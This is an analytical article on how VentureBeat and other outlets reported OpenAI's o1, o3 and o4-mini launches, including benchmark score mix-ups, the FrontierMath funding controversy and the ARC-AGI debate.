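# Carl Franzen's reporting on OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning model launches

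## Carl Franzen, VentureBeat and the launch articles

Carl Franzen is a technology journalist and the executive editor of VentureBeat, an American news site read by many of the people who choose and buy technology for businesses. On 12 September 2024 he reported the launch of o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI designed to spend time working through a problem before answering. Over the next seven months VentureBeat covered the models that followed, up to the release of o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. Its writers drew on OpenAI's test scores and published safety findings, and on results and opinions from outside the company. Franzen did not write all of this coverage, and the authorship of three of the six main articles remains unconfirmed.

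Carl Franzen has more than 15 years' experience as a digital journalist and editorial strategist, including work at Popular Science, The Verge and Vice, according to the Improve the News profile *Carl Franzen*. His website also lists pieces for Talking Points Memo, Quartz, Medium and the ride-hailing company Lyft. They include an investigation of the online campaign against SOPA and PIPA, two US copyright bills, and features on manufacturing in space and on fitting old petrol cars with electric motors. He is particularly interested in AI video. He wrote an essay for VentureBeat on AI as the sixth great revolution in filmmaking, and his newsletter, Prompt Scene, profiles artists who work with AI tools.

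Franzen and Michael Nuñez, VentureBeat's editorial director, cover the same topics, according to *Recipe Card* (Gage, 2026), a profile of the pair for journalists' contacts in the media trade. An unsigned VentureBeat story about OpenAI could therefore come from either man or from another reporter on the staff.

### The models and the basic terms

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers, writing intermediate text called a chain of thought. On a hard algebra question, it may try one method, find a mistake and start again. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI Announces o1 Model And ChatGPT Pro ($200/Mo)*, attributed this ability to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model's successful attempts. The extra text takes time and computing power, and OpenAI can allow more or less of it for the same question.

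The early version, o1-preview, handled only text. Franzen (2024), in *Forget GPT-5! OpenAI launches new AI model family o1 claiming PhD-level performance*, reported OpenAI's caution that the older GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses, since o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files and images. OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day. The full text of Franzen's article (VentureBeat, 2024) described o1-mini as 80% cheaper than o1-preview and suited to programmers and researchers who didn't need the larger model's broader knowledge. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Pro plan with reasoning-optimized o1 pro mode LLM* (2024) described the tradeoff as some loss of quality in return for speed.

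The full o1 replaced the preview on 5 December 2024. It could analyse images, and VentureBeat (2024) reported that it answered faster and made 34% fewer major errors on difficult problems than o1-preview. That day, OpenAI also began selling ChatGPT Pro, a $200 monthly subscription. Subscribers got o1 pro mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes as a version of o1 that uses more computing power on the hardest problems.

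Two weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini. It skipped the name "o2" because of the telephone company O2, as VentureBeat explained in *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* (2024). Neither model was available to the public yet. When OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January, it described the model as the most cost-efficient in the series. Developers could set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, trading speed against accuracy. The model's small size was also a drawback, as users found that it lacked broad knowledge of the world and struggled to recall facts, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

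OpenAI released the larger o3 in stages. It first used the model as the basis of deep research, a research agent launched within days of o3-mini, and then released o3 itself on 16 April 2025 alongside o4-mini, a small model from the next generation. Nuñez (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini, AI models that ‘think with images’* that both could work with images as part of their reasoning. They could also search the web, run code, analyse files and generate images within a single task.

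Coverage of all these models repeatedly cites benchmarks and system cards. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing models, such as the problems from a mathematics contest. The score is often the share of correct answers, though it can depend heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. A system card is OpenAI's own report on a model's safety tests and risk ratings, although outside groups carry out some of the tests.

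### The articles and their authors

Of the six articles at the core of VentureBeat's coverage, five report an announcement or release on the day it happened. The sixth, by Ben Dickson, appeared four days after the o3 announcement and covers the model's result on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and the debate that followed. The o3-mini article ran in VentureBeat as *It's here* (2025) and also circulates as *OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model arrives to counter DeepSeek* (2025).

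| Date | Headline or subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | *Forget GPT-5!*, on the launch of o1-preview and o1-mini | Franzen, confirmed |
| 5 December 2024 | *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate, debuts ChatGPT Pro* | VentureBeat, byline unconfirmed |
| 20 December 2024 | *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* | VentureBeat, byline unconfirmed |
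| 24 December 2024 | o3's ARC-AGI result and the debate about it | Ben Dickson, confirmed |
| 31 January 2025 | *It's here: OpenAI's o3-mini advanced reasoning model arrives to counter DeepSeek's rise* | VentureBeat, byline unconfirmed |
| 16 April 2025 | *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini*, on the release of both models | Nuñez, confirmed |

The credit to Franzen comes from a blog about AI in higher education, which reprinted the opening of his article on 25 September 2024 under his name. The same blog credited Nuñez when it excerpted the April 2025 article. Another blog reposted the 20 December and 31 January articles without an author's name. Franzen may well have written one or more of the three unconfirmed pieces, given his subject and his job, but that is a guess, so it is safer to attribute them to VentureBeat. No other article on these models up to mid-2025 has a confirmed Franzen byline,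 including coverage of o3 and o4-mini after their release.

### The usual shape of a launch article

A launch article is a news story published on the day a company announces or releases a model. Franzen's September article is a good example. He began with the long wait for GPT-5, the expected successor to OpenAI's GPT-4, then covered the announcement and the terms of access. Paying ChatGPT Plus users could send 30 messages a week to o1-preview and 50 to o1-mini. He then described the uses OpenAI had in mind, such as helping physicists with formulas for quantum optics and helping medical researchers annotate cell data. After that he covered benchmark scores, the cheaper model and safety, and he closed with OpenAI's plans to add web browsing and file uploads.

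The later articles have most of the same parts in different proportions. Much of the 5 December article was about the subscription. VentureBeat compared its $200 price with $20 for ChatGPT Plus and $30 for ChatGPT Team, and mentioned ten grants of free access for medical researchers. It also relayed a demonstration that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had posted on X, in which o1 thought for 45 seconds and then wrote three paragraphs about strawberries without the letter "e". Near the end, VentureBeat covered competing reasoning models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek that had beaten o1-preview on some outside benchmarks.

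OpenAI was not yet selling o3 or o3-mini on 20 December, so VentureBeat had no price to report and explained how researchers could apply to test the models for safety. Applicants had until 10 January 2025 to fill in a form with links to their papers and code, say which model they wanted and describe what they would do with it. The article also had an unusually long passage on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model its written safety rules and training it to reason about them before answering.

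At the end of January, VentureBeat built its o3-mini article around a comparison with DeepSeek's R1, a newly released reasoning model that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. R1's prices were $0.14 and $0.55, so o3-mini cost about eight times as much. But VentureBeat put o3-mini's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, at 200,000 tokens, against roughly 130,000 for R1. VentureBeat also said that some Western companies would worry about sending their data to a service in China. It ended by asking whether OpenAI could keep its customers, "especially in the enterprise", when rivals were cheaper.

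That question suits the readership, because a company's technology buyer needs to know on the first day whether a model is available, what it costs and which features are missing. A reporter can answer those questions quickly, but it takes longer to establish whether the model reasons better than its rivals.

### What a reporter could check on the day

In a small test while preparing the September article, VentureBeat tried to make an illustration with the new model and could not. Franzen then found the explanation on OpenAI's developer website, where the company said the models supported only text.

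Checking a benchmark score was much harder. The 2024 edition of AIME, the US mathematics contest that OpenAI used as a benchmark, had 30 problems. A Plus subscriber with 30 messages a week could have put each problem to o1-preview only once that week. Developers could send more through OpenAI's API, but at first only if they were in usage tier 5, the company's top customer category. A fair comparison would also have meant running other models on the same problems under the same conditions, which few reporters could do before an afternoon deadline.

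Reporters could, however, compare OpenAI's headline claims with its own more detailed figures, because the company had published a research post with benchmark results and a system card by the time o1-preview came out. It released an updated system card with the full o1. OpenAI put the o3-mini card online before announcing that the model was available, which gave reporters a little extra time. Since all of these documents came from OpenAI, reporters could use them to catch a careless summary or a missing qualification, but not to find out whether an outside tester would get the same result. On the day of the o1 release, Romero linked to the system card and told readers that they would have to wait for independent testing.

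OpenAI advertised o3-mini as 24% faster than o1-mini, and VentureBeat wanted to express that in seconds. Its writer took o1-mini's response time of 12.8 seconds from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently measures AI models, and divided it by 1.24 to get 10.32 seconds for o3-mini. This treats the claim as a 24% rise in speed, whereas a 24% cut in waiting time would give about 9.7 seconds. Either figure is an estimate that combines an outside measurement of the old model with OpenAI's claim about the new one. Nobody outside the company had yet timed o3-mini for the article.

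Even basic facts about a launch could be uncertain. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers would get the full o1 immediately, whereas DeepLearning.AI, in *Higher Reasoning*, described it as exclusive to the $200 plan. Screenshots leaked before the launch support VentureBeat's account. They came from the engineer Tibor Blaho and showed limited o1 access for Plus users. VentureBeat had described them in *OpenAI appears to offer ChatGPT Pro at $200 per month* and had asked OpenAI to confirm them.

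OpenAI's motives were even harder to determine. VentureBeat noted that the company had announced o3-mini before DeepSeek released R1, which made the January launch look less like a reaction. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cited a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have planned the release in December and moved it up in January. Only someone with sources inside the company could have learned of that change.

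The o3 announcement gave reporters the least to work with. Willison (2024), a software developer who kept live notes on the event, guessed from its title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", that there would be no new model to try, and called this "a little disappointing". Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, also described the event as a preview. Journalists had only OpenAI's word for most of the figures that day. The ARC-AGI score was an exception, because the ARC Prize organisation, which runs that benchmark, had verified it and confirmed it during the livestream.

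## How the articles used OpenAI's benchmark scores

In his September article for VentureBeat, Franzen wrote that o1-preview had solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, and a few paragraphs later he put its score on the same exam at 74%. Both figures came from OpenAI, but they were scores for the full o1, which OpenAI did not release until December.

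### The scores in the September article

The exam was AIME, which has 15 problems. OpenAI published its detailed results on launch day in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). When the full o1 answered each problem once, it solved 11.1 problems on average, for a single-try score of 74%. When it answered each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, the average rose to 12.5 problems, for a consensus score of 83%. With 1,000 answers per problem and a trained scoring function to choose among them, the model reached 93%.

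o1-preview scored much lower, at 44.6% on a single try and 56.7% by consensus, or between six and nine problems out of 15. The single-try score is more relevant to ChatGPT users, because people usually ask a question once. Under the weekly message limit, a subscriber would have needed more than two weeks to collect 64 answers to one problem.

Even so, o1-preview scored more than four times as high as GPT-4o on both measures. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on a single try and 13.4% by consensus. Franzen's comparison of 83% with 13% seems to have used consensus scores for both models, so its only error was the name of the newer model.

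| Model | AIME, single try | AIME, consensus of 64 | Codeforces percentile | GPQA Diamond, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 11th | 50.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 62nd | 73.3% |
| o1-mini | 70.0% | not given | 86th | 60.0% |
| o1 (unreleased) | 74.4% | 83.3% | 89th | 77.3% |

Because of the 74% figure, Franzen wrongly wrote that o1-mini, with 70%, nearly matched o1-preview. The mistake could have affected what readers bought. OpenAI (2024), in its separate post on o1-mini, compared that 70% with the full o1's 74.4% and said that o1-mini outperformed o1-preview. o1-mini scored 25 points higher than o1-preview at a fifth of the price. A developer who wanted help with contest-style mathematics had no reason to pay for o1-preview, though it had more world knowledge and did better on science questions.

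Franzen also gave o1-preview the full o1's result on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and rates the entrants. He placed o1-preview in the 89th percentile. OpenAI had reported that percentile for the full o1, which earned a rating of 1,673 in simulated contests that allowed ten submissions per problem. OpenAI rated o1-preview at 1,258, in the 62nd percentile.

Franzen correctly gave o1-mini's Codeforces rating as 1,650, but wrote that this put the model among the "top 86%" of programmers. OpenAI had put it in the 86th percentile, meaning it did better than about 86% of competitors and was in the top 14%. A programmer in the top 86% might have beaten only 14% of the field. The error made the model look worse than it was, so haste seems a likelier cause than a wish to flatter OpenAI.

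### The PhD-level claim

One of Franzen's subheadings stated that o1-preview "performs at PhD levels". In *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI (2024) instead made this claim about "the next model update", the full o1, which it said performed similarly to PhD students on difficult tasks in physics, chemistry and biology.

OpenAI's data give some support for applying the claim to o1-preview. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts with PhDs recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70%, according to a passage from *Nature* on the website Human Progress. The o1-preview model also beat them, scoring 73.3% on a single try. It scored 89.4% in physics but only 65.9% in biology and 59.9% in chemistry.

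A higher score on this test is still a narrow basis for the phrase "PhD levels". Franzen left out OpenAI's caution, in its research post, that even the full o1 was not more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. Doing a PhD also involves choosing a question and working on it for years, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

An outside test gives less support to OpenAI's score of 73.3% for o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. The research institute Epoch AI runs its own evaluations of many companies' models, and its *o1-preview* gives the model 50%, one point above GPT-4o and well below OpenAI's experts. Epoch AI's score for the full o1, listed for comparison in its *o3*, is 77%, almost exactly what OpenAI reported. So Epoch AI's methods don't always produce much lower scores, and something specific to the o1-preview test may explain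 the gap. The 50% is a reason to be less sure of OpenAI's 73.3%, but I wouldn't simply replace one with the other.

Epoch AI's mathematics results fit OpenAI's account better. On a practice contest modelled on AIME, o1-preview scored 31% and GPT-4o scored 6%. On the hardest problems from MATH, an older collection of competition questions, they scored 82% and 51%. Both tests showed a large improvement in mathematics, and o1-preview's score on the practice contest was much closer to OpenAI's 44.6% than to the 83% in Franzen's article.

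### Why the mistake was easy to make

Franzen's headline described OpenAI as "claiming" PhD-level performance, and he attributed several statements in the article to the company, including its account of which users would benefit. However, he reported the 83%, 74% and 89th percentile figures without naming OpenAI as their source.

OpenAI's product post was also confusing. It announced o1-preview, then reported that "the reasoning model" had scored 83%, without naming it. A careful reader could work out from the preceding sentences that OpenAI meant the next update, but someone skimming on deadline would naturally assume it meant the model on sale. A copy dated the following day, OpenAI's *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (2024), has the same wording, so OpenAI did not introduce the ambiguity in a later edit.

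Gizmodo's *OpenAI Releases Its Highly Anticipated GPT-o1 Model* also credited o1-preview with both the 83% score and the 89th percentile ranking, but presented them as results OpenAI was promoting. The technology site TechSpot also did not clearly distinguish between the models, but it attributed the performance claims to OpenAI and warned that benchmarks can be unreliable.

Some writers distinguished between the models on launch day. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers, reported 56.7% for o1-preview and 83% for the "upcoming" full o1. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* listed the two models' results separately, noted that o1 was still unavailable and placed o1-preview in the 62nd percentile on Codeforces. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases o1-mini, a model optimized STEM reasoning, costs*, written for business readers, correctly compared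 o1-mini's 70% with the full o1's 74.4%. To find the separate scores, a reporter had to open the research post or the o1-mini post.

VentureBeat (2024) repeated the mistake three months later, when the full o1 came out on 5 December. Its article on the release again reported that o1-preview had solved 83% of the problems, but it was the full model that had achieved that score.

### The o3 figures in December

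On 20 December, during its o3 announcement, OpenAI showed a chart with the correct AIME scores: 56.7% for o1-preview, 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3 (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). VentureBeat's article that day, *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*, reported the 96.7% and said o3 had missed only one question.

The article did not mention how many answers o3 had given to each problem. The chart was labelled only "accuracy", but its figures for o1-preview and o1 match the consensus scores OpenAI had published in September, so the o3 score was probably a consensus score too. If so, someone asking o3 each question once might have seen a lower success rate.

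VentureBeat also reported that o3 had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and reached a Codeforces rating of 2,727, above the 2,665 of OpenAI's chief scientist. VentureBeat put o3 22.8 percentage points ahead of o1 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. It gave neither model's score, so readers could not tell whether o3 fixed most of the problems or only a few. Enterprise AI World's *Final Day of the 12 Days of OpenAI Brings o3 and o3-mini* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, had put o3's score at about 71.7%. That implies roughly 49% for o1.

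The last of OpenAI's own figures was 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. VentureBeat added that no other model had exceeded 2%.

Just before this list, VentureBeat described the benchmarks as "shared by OpenAI", but it did not give the number of attempts, the computing power or the tools used for any of the five results. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* printed nearly the same figures and warned that they came from OpenAI's internal evaluations and that outside tests would give a clearer picture.

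### What happened to the FrontierMath score

Epoch AI created FrontierMath with help from expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI keeps the problems unpublished so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. A score of 25% was therefore striking.

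VentureBeat left out an important condition that Chen gave during the livestream. He said o3 could get over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model use an unusually large amount of computing power while answering.

Two days after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of around 10%. A TechCrunch report on the discrepancy, which BusinessGhana reprinted, pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's finding. VentureBeat had reported only the upper score.

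There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- **The model was different.** OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, that the released version was not the same one. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.
- **The testing setup was different.** In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the institute suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests.
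- **The problems were different.** OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

Nobody has shown how much each of these contributed. Epoch AI tested a different model under different conditions, so its 10% result does not prove that the December score was false. It does mean that the 25.2% was a poor guide to the product customers eventually got. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, sensibly advised readers to check the version numbers of both the model and the test. She also reported that the smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, ahead of o3.

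There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

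The arrangement became controversial in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained about it on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder reported that, according to the contractor's post, most contributors had believed only Epoch AI would use their problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the material, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used the problems to train o3.

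Access to the solutions matters because a model trained on them can repeat an answer without being able to solve the problem. Even without training on them, a company could use the problems to choose which version of a model to keep. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did either. The holdout set was the obvious way to check, but Epoch AI was still finalising it when it published its clarification.

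VentureBeat could not have reported all of this on 20 December, because Epoch AI had only just disclosed the funding and did not explain OpenAI's access to the problems until January. But Chen made his remark about computing power during the event, so VentureBeat could have included it.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. o3's scores of 25.2% and 10% both predate those corrections.

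### Speed and tool use in the 2025 articles

VentureBeat estimated o3-mini's speed in *OpenAI’s o3-mini reasoning model arrives to counter DeepSeek*, where the writer said that OpenAI had given no specific number behind its claim of 24% faster responses. But OpenAI's release post gives average times of 7.7 seconds for o3-mini and 10.16 seconds for o1-mini, so this was a smaller case of a missed figure, unless OpenAI added the times later.

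The published times also make clear that OpenAI's 24% was a cut in waiting time, from 10.16 to 7.7 seconds. VentureBeat estimated 10.32 seconds for the new model, slightly longer than OpenAI's time for the old one, partly because it used outside data, in which response time was measured differently.

Nuñez was more careful about test conditions in his April 2025 article for VentureBeat. He reported that o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME "when given access to a Python interpreter", so the model could write and run code during the exam. Human contestants can't do this, and a program can solve some contest problems by checking every possible answer. Stating this condition let readers see that the score was not directly comparable with o3's 96.7% on the previous year's exam. Nuñez did not say how many attempts the figure covered. It must be an average over repeated runs, since one wrong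 answer in a single run of 30 problems would lower the score to 96.7%.

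## The ARC-AGI score and the skeptical responses

o3's ARC-AGI score led some people to ask whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person across a very wide range of mental tasks. The score was the only main o3 result that an outside organisation had confirmed on 20 December 2024. That organisation, ARC Prize, ran the test itself and published the conditions the same day, so reporters could read them alongside the score.

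### How the puzzles work

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to slide each object until it touches a wall. Solvers need only basic ideas such as objects, boundaries and spatial relationships. The version of o3 that ARC Prize tested could not take in images, so it received each grid as rows of digits representing colours.

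The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, as Lambert (2024) explained in *OpenAI's o3: The grand finale of AI in 2024*. A model trained on millions of algebra problems can do well at algebra and still be slow to learn anything else. Chollet therefore wanted puzzles that a model could not prepare for by memorising examples. Language models did very badly on them for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. The full o1 then scored 32% at its high setting.

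ARC Prize publishes 400 easier puzzles for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. It holds back two more sets of 100 puzzles each, one private and one "semi-private". The o3 scores in the headlines come from the semi-private set.

### ARC Prize's conditions and VentureBeat's sentence

Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of computing power. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% and stayed within the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5%.

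ARC Prize put the cost of the lower setting at about $20 per puzzle. It did not give a cost for the higher one that day, as Willison (2024) noted, but multiplying $20 by 172 gives roughly $3,400. ARC Prize has since estimated both costs using the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI product, and now lists $26 and $4,560. Chollet said he could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle.

OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training had helped. o3 still failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles at the higher setting, although people find those puzzles straightforward. Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and said that GPT-4 could not have matched it with more computing power, but he also said that o3 was not AGI.

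VentureBeat covered the ARC-AGI score in one sentence of *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*. It reported that o3 "triples o1's score and surpasses 85%", that the ARC Prize team had verified this live, and that the result was "a milestone in conceptual reasoning". It left out the computing power, the cost, the training puzzles and the failures.

Those omissions change the meaning of the sentence. Only the expensive run passed 85%, and the run that qualified for the leaderboard fell more than nine points short. OpenAI did not win ARC Prize's main award, which also required a low running cost and open-source code, but a reader who knew the award's threshold was 85% might have assumed it had. "Triples" also overstated the gain, since o3 scored 2.7 times o1's 32% at the higher setting and 2.4 times at the lower one.

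Goldman made nearly the opposite choice in Fortune that afternoon. She gave no ARC-AGI score or cost, so readers could not judge the size of the improvement. But she asked whether o3 was AGI and reported Chollet's answer, including his remark on X that o3 still could not solve a "fair number" of simple tasks. VentureBeat could have added that caution in one sentence. Companies deciding what to buy would have found the cost of the higher setting at least as useful.

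### Ben Dickson's report on the debate

Four days later, Ben Dickson gave VentureBeat's readers most of the missing context in *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* (2024). Dickson gave both scores, explained the puzzles, reported the cost of the lower setting and said near the top that the result did not prove anyone had achieved AGI.

Franzen took much of the skeptical case from Chollet, who had also provided the strongest praise. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would still score over 95% without practice. He argued that AGI would have arrived only when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

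The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objected to o3's training on the puzzles. A solver "should not need much specific 'training'" on them, she wrote, because the benchmark was meant to test how well it handled something new. She suggested testing these models on variations of the puzzles, or on problems that used the same concepts in a different setting. If o3 had learned the concepts, it should still do well. In her own post, *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell also argued that an intelligent system should use little computing power on a new task. She made that criticism of earlier ARC results in 2024, but it applies more strongly to a model that makes 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

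Dickson did not include OpenAI's reply about the training, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered in *o3, Oh My*. Rhythm Garg of OpenAI said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training material and that the company had not tuned the final model further for them. This conflicts with Dickson's statement that OpenAI had "fine-tuned" o3 on the set. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the training raised serious questions about the announcement. Mowshowitz disagreed, noting that earlier record-holders had trained on far more puzzles, many of them artificial, and that OpenAI had given o3 only a very simple instruction.

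Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on fairness, since ARC Prize published the training puzzles for people to use. Mitchell's point about what the score measures is still valid. Only a test of the same model without training on those puzzles could have shown how much they affected the score.

Mowshowitz also relayed a different explanation from Mike Bober-Irizar, who had found that language models do much worse on larger grids, whereas people do not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. Some of o3's improvement may therefore have come from keeping better track of a long list of digits. If so, the jump in reasoning was smaller than it looked, and the older models' scores had understated their reasoning.

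### The disagreement over how o3 worked

Dickson also covered at length a more technical dispute over how o3 works. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought while a second model judged which were promising. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o3 could be a single language model writing out its answers in the ordinary way. Nat McAleese of OpenAI supported Lambert's view, saying o3 was the product of more reinforcement learning than o1. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called the combination of search and current reinforcement learning a "dead end".

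Lambert based his argument partly on token counts. At the higher setting, o3 produced 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles with 1,024 attempts each, or about 55,000 tokens per attempt, which is a believable length for one chain of thought. If OpenAI then took the most common answer, as it had done for o1's consensus scores, an elaborate search wasn't needed to explain the result. ARC Prize's total for the lower setting, 33.5 million tokens, also works out to about 55,000 per attempt, so the extra computing power seems to have gone to more attempts of about the same length. This doesn't rule out a search, but it removes the main reason for assuming one.

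The dispute affects two of the weaknesses that Dickson's article attributed to o3, its reliance on outside verifiers while answering and on human-labelled reasoning during training. Both claims came from Chollet's theory of how the model worked, which Chollet had called speculation.

Dickson also misread the token counts. He wrote that o3 used 33 million tokens on each puzzle at the lower setting and billions at the higher one, but those were totals for all 100 puzzles. The averages per puzzle were about 335,000 and 57 million. He could have caught the mistake from his own cost figure of $20 per puzzle, since 33 million tokens would have cost about $2,000 at o1's price of $60 per million.

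Despite these errors, Dickson told readers far more about the result than VentureBeat had on launch day. The extra four days helped, but his main source, Chollet's post, had been online since the announcement.

### Outside opinions in the launch articles

Franzen quoted no independent critic in his September article on o1-preview. OpenAI's warning about GPT-4o and VentureBeat's failed image test were useful to someone deciding whether to switch models, but neither tested whether o1-preview was better at reasoning.

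In its December article on the full o1, VentureBeat judged OpenAI against the Alibaba and DeepSeek models, but it did not say on which benchmarks they had beaten o1-preview, or by how much. The comparison was also already slightly out of date, since OpenAI was replacing o1-preview that day.

DeepSeek played a bigger part in the o3-mini article, *OpenAI’s o3-mini reasoning model arrives to counter DeepSeek*. VentureBeat compared prices and told readers that they could download and freely modify R1 but not o3-mini. It added that o3-mini could not process images and that a Google rival could handle up to five times as much text at once. These were real drawbacks for customers. But VentureBeat also wrote, without attributing the claim to OpenAI, that o3-mini could perform at the level of a PhD student, and it quoted no outside researcher about it.

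Nuñez began his April 2025 article by saying experts called o3 and o4-mini a "step change", but he named no independent expert who had said so. Most of his quotations came from OpenAI's staff. Near the end he quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people adopt AI, calling o3 ["a very strong model, but still a jagged one"](VentureBeat).

 

"Jagged" here means that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. Chollet had found the same unevenness in o3, which failed some easy puzzles. Nuñez gave no example and closed with his own view that AI had begun to "truly see the world".

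### Franzen on a skeptical paper from Apple

Franzen covered skepticism about reasoning models at length in June 2025, in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*. The article discussed "The Illusion of Thinking", a 53-page paper in which Apple researchers argued that these models match patterns and do not truly reason. The researchers tested several models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero on the hardest versions. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles became very difficult, which the researchers took as a sign of giving up.

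Franzen explained these findings clearly, then gave most of his space to the paper's critics. Their main objection was that a model can run out of room before it finishes listing the moves, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and a 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767. Alex Lawsen, who wrote a rebuttal with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, reported that models did much better when he asked for a short program to generate the moves. He also said some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

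The objection about length is strong, because a model that runs out of space has not necessarily failed to reason. The programming test is weaker evidence. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce a familiar program without planning the moves itself. Franzen nevertheless wrote that changing the format had removed the collapse entirely.

Franzen added his own objection that Apple had not tested people on the same puzzles, so nobody could tell whether human accuracy would fall in a similar way. He raised this with the researchers on X and by email but had received no reply by publication. He also said that VentureBeat's staff were not machine-learning researchers and were not prepared to call Apple wrong, and he warned businesses against relying too heavily on artificial benchmarks.

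That was much closer scrutiny than he had given OpenAI's scores in September, partly because he had more time and a published rebuttal to work from. Still, his question about how the researchers had run their test would have been just as useful on the day o1-preview came out.

### The o3 that customers received

When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, ARC Prize added a notice to its December post that the released model differed from the one it had tested. Nuñez did not mention the difference or ARC-AGI in his launch article.

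Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave more detail on the differences. The released o3 had less computing power for each answer. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, although the training data probably included some of the public puzzles.

| Model | Setting | Score on the original ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | high | 32% |
| o3, December 2024 test version | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
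| o3, December 2024 test version | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| o3, April 2025 release | low | 41% |
| o3, April 2025 release | medium | 53% |

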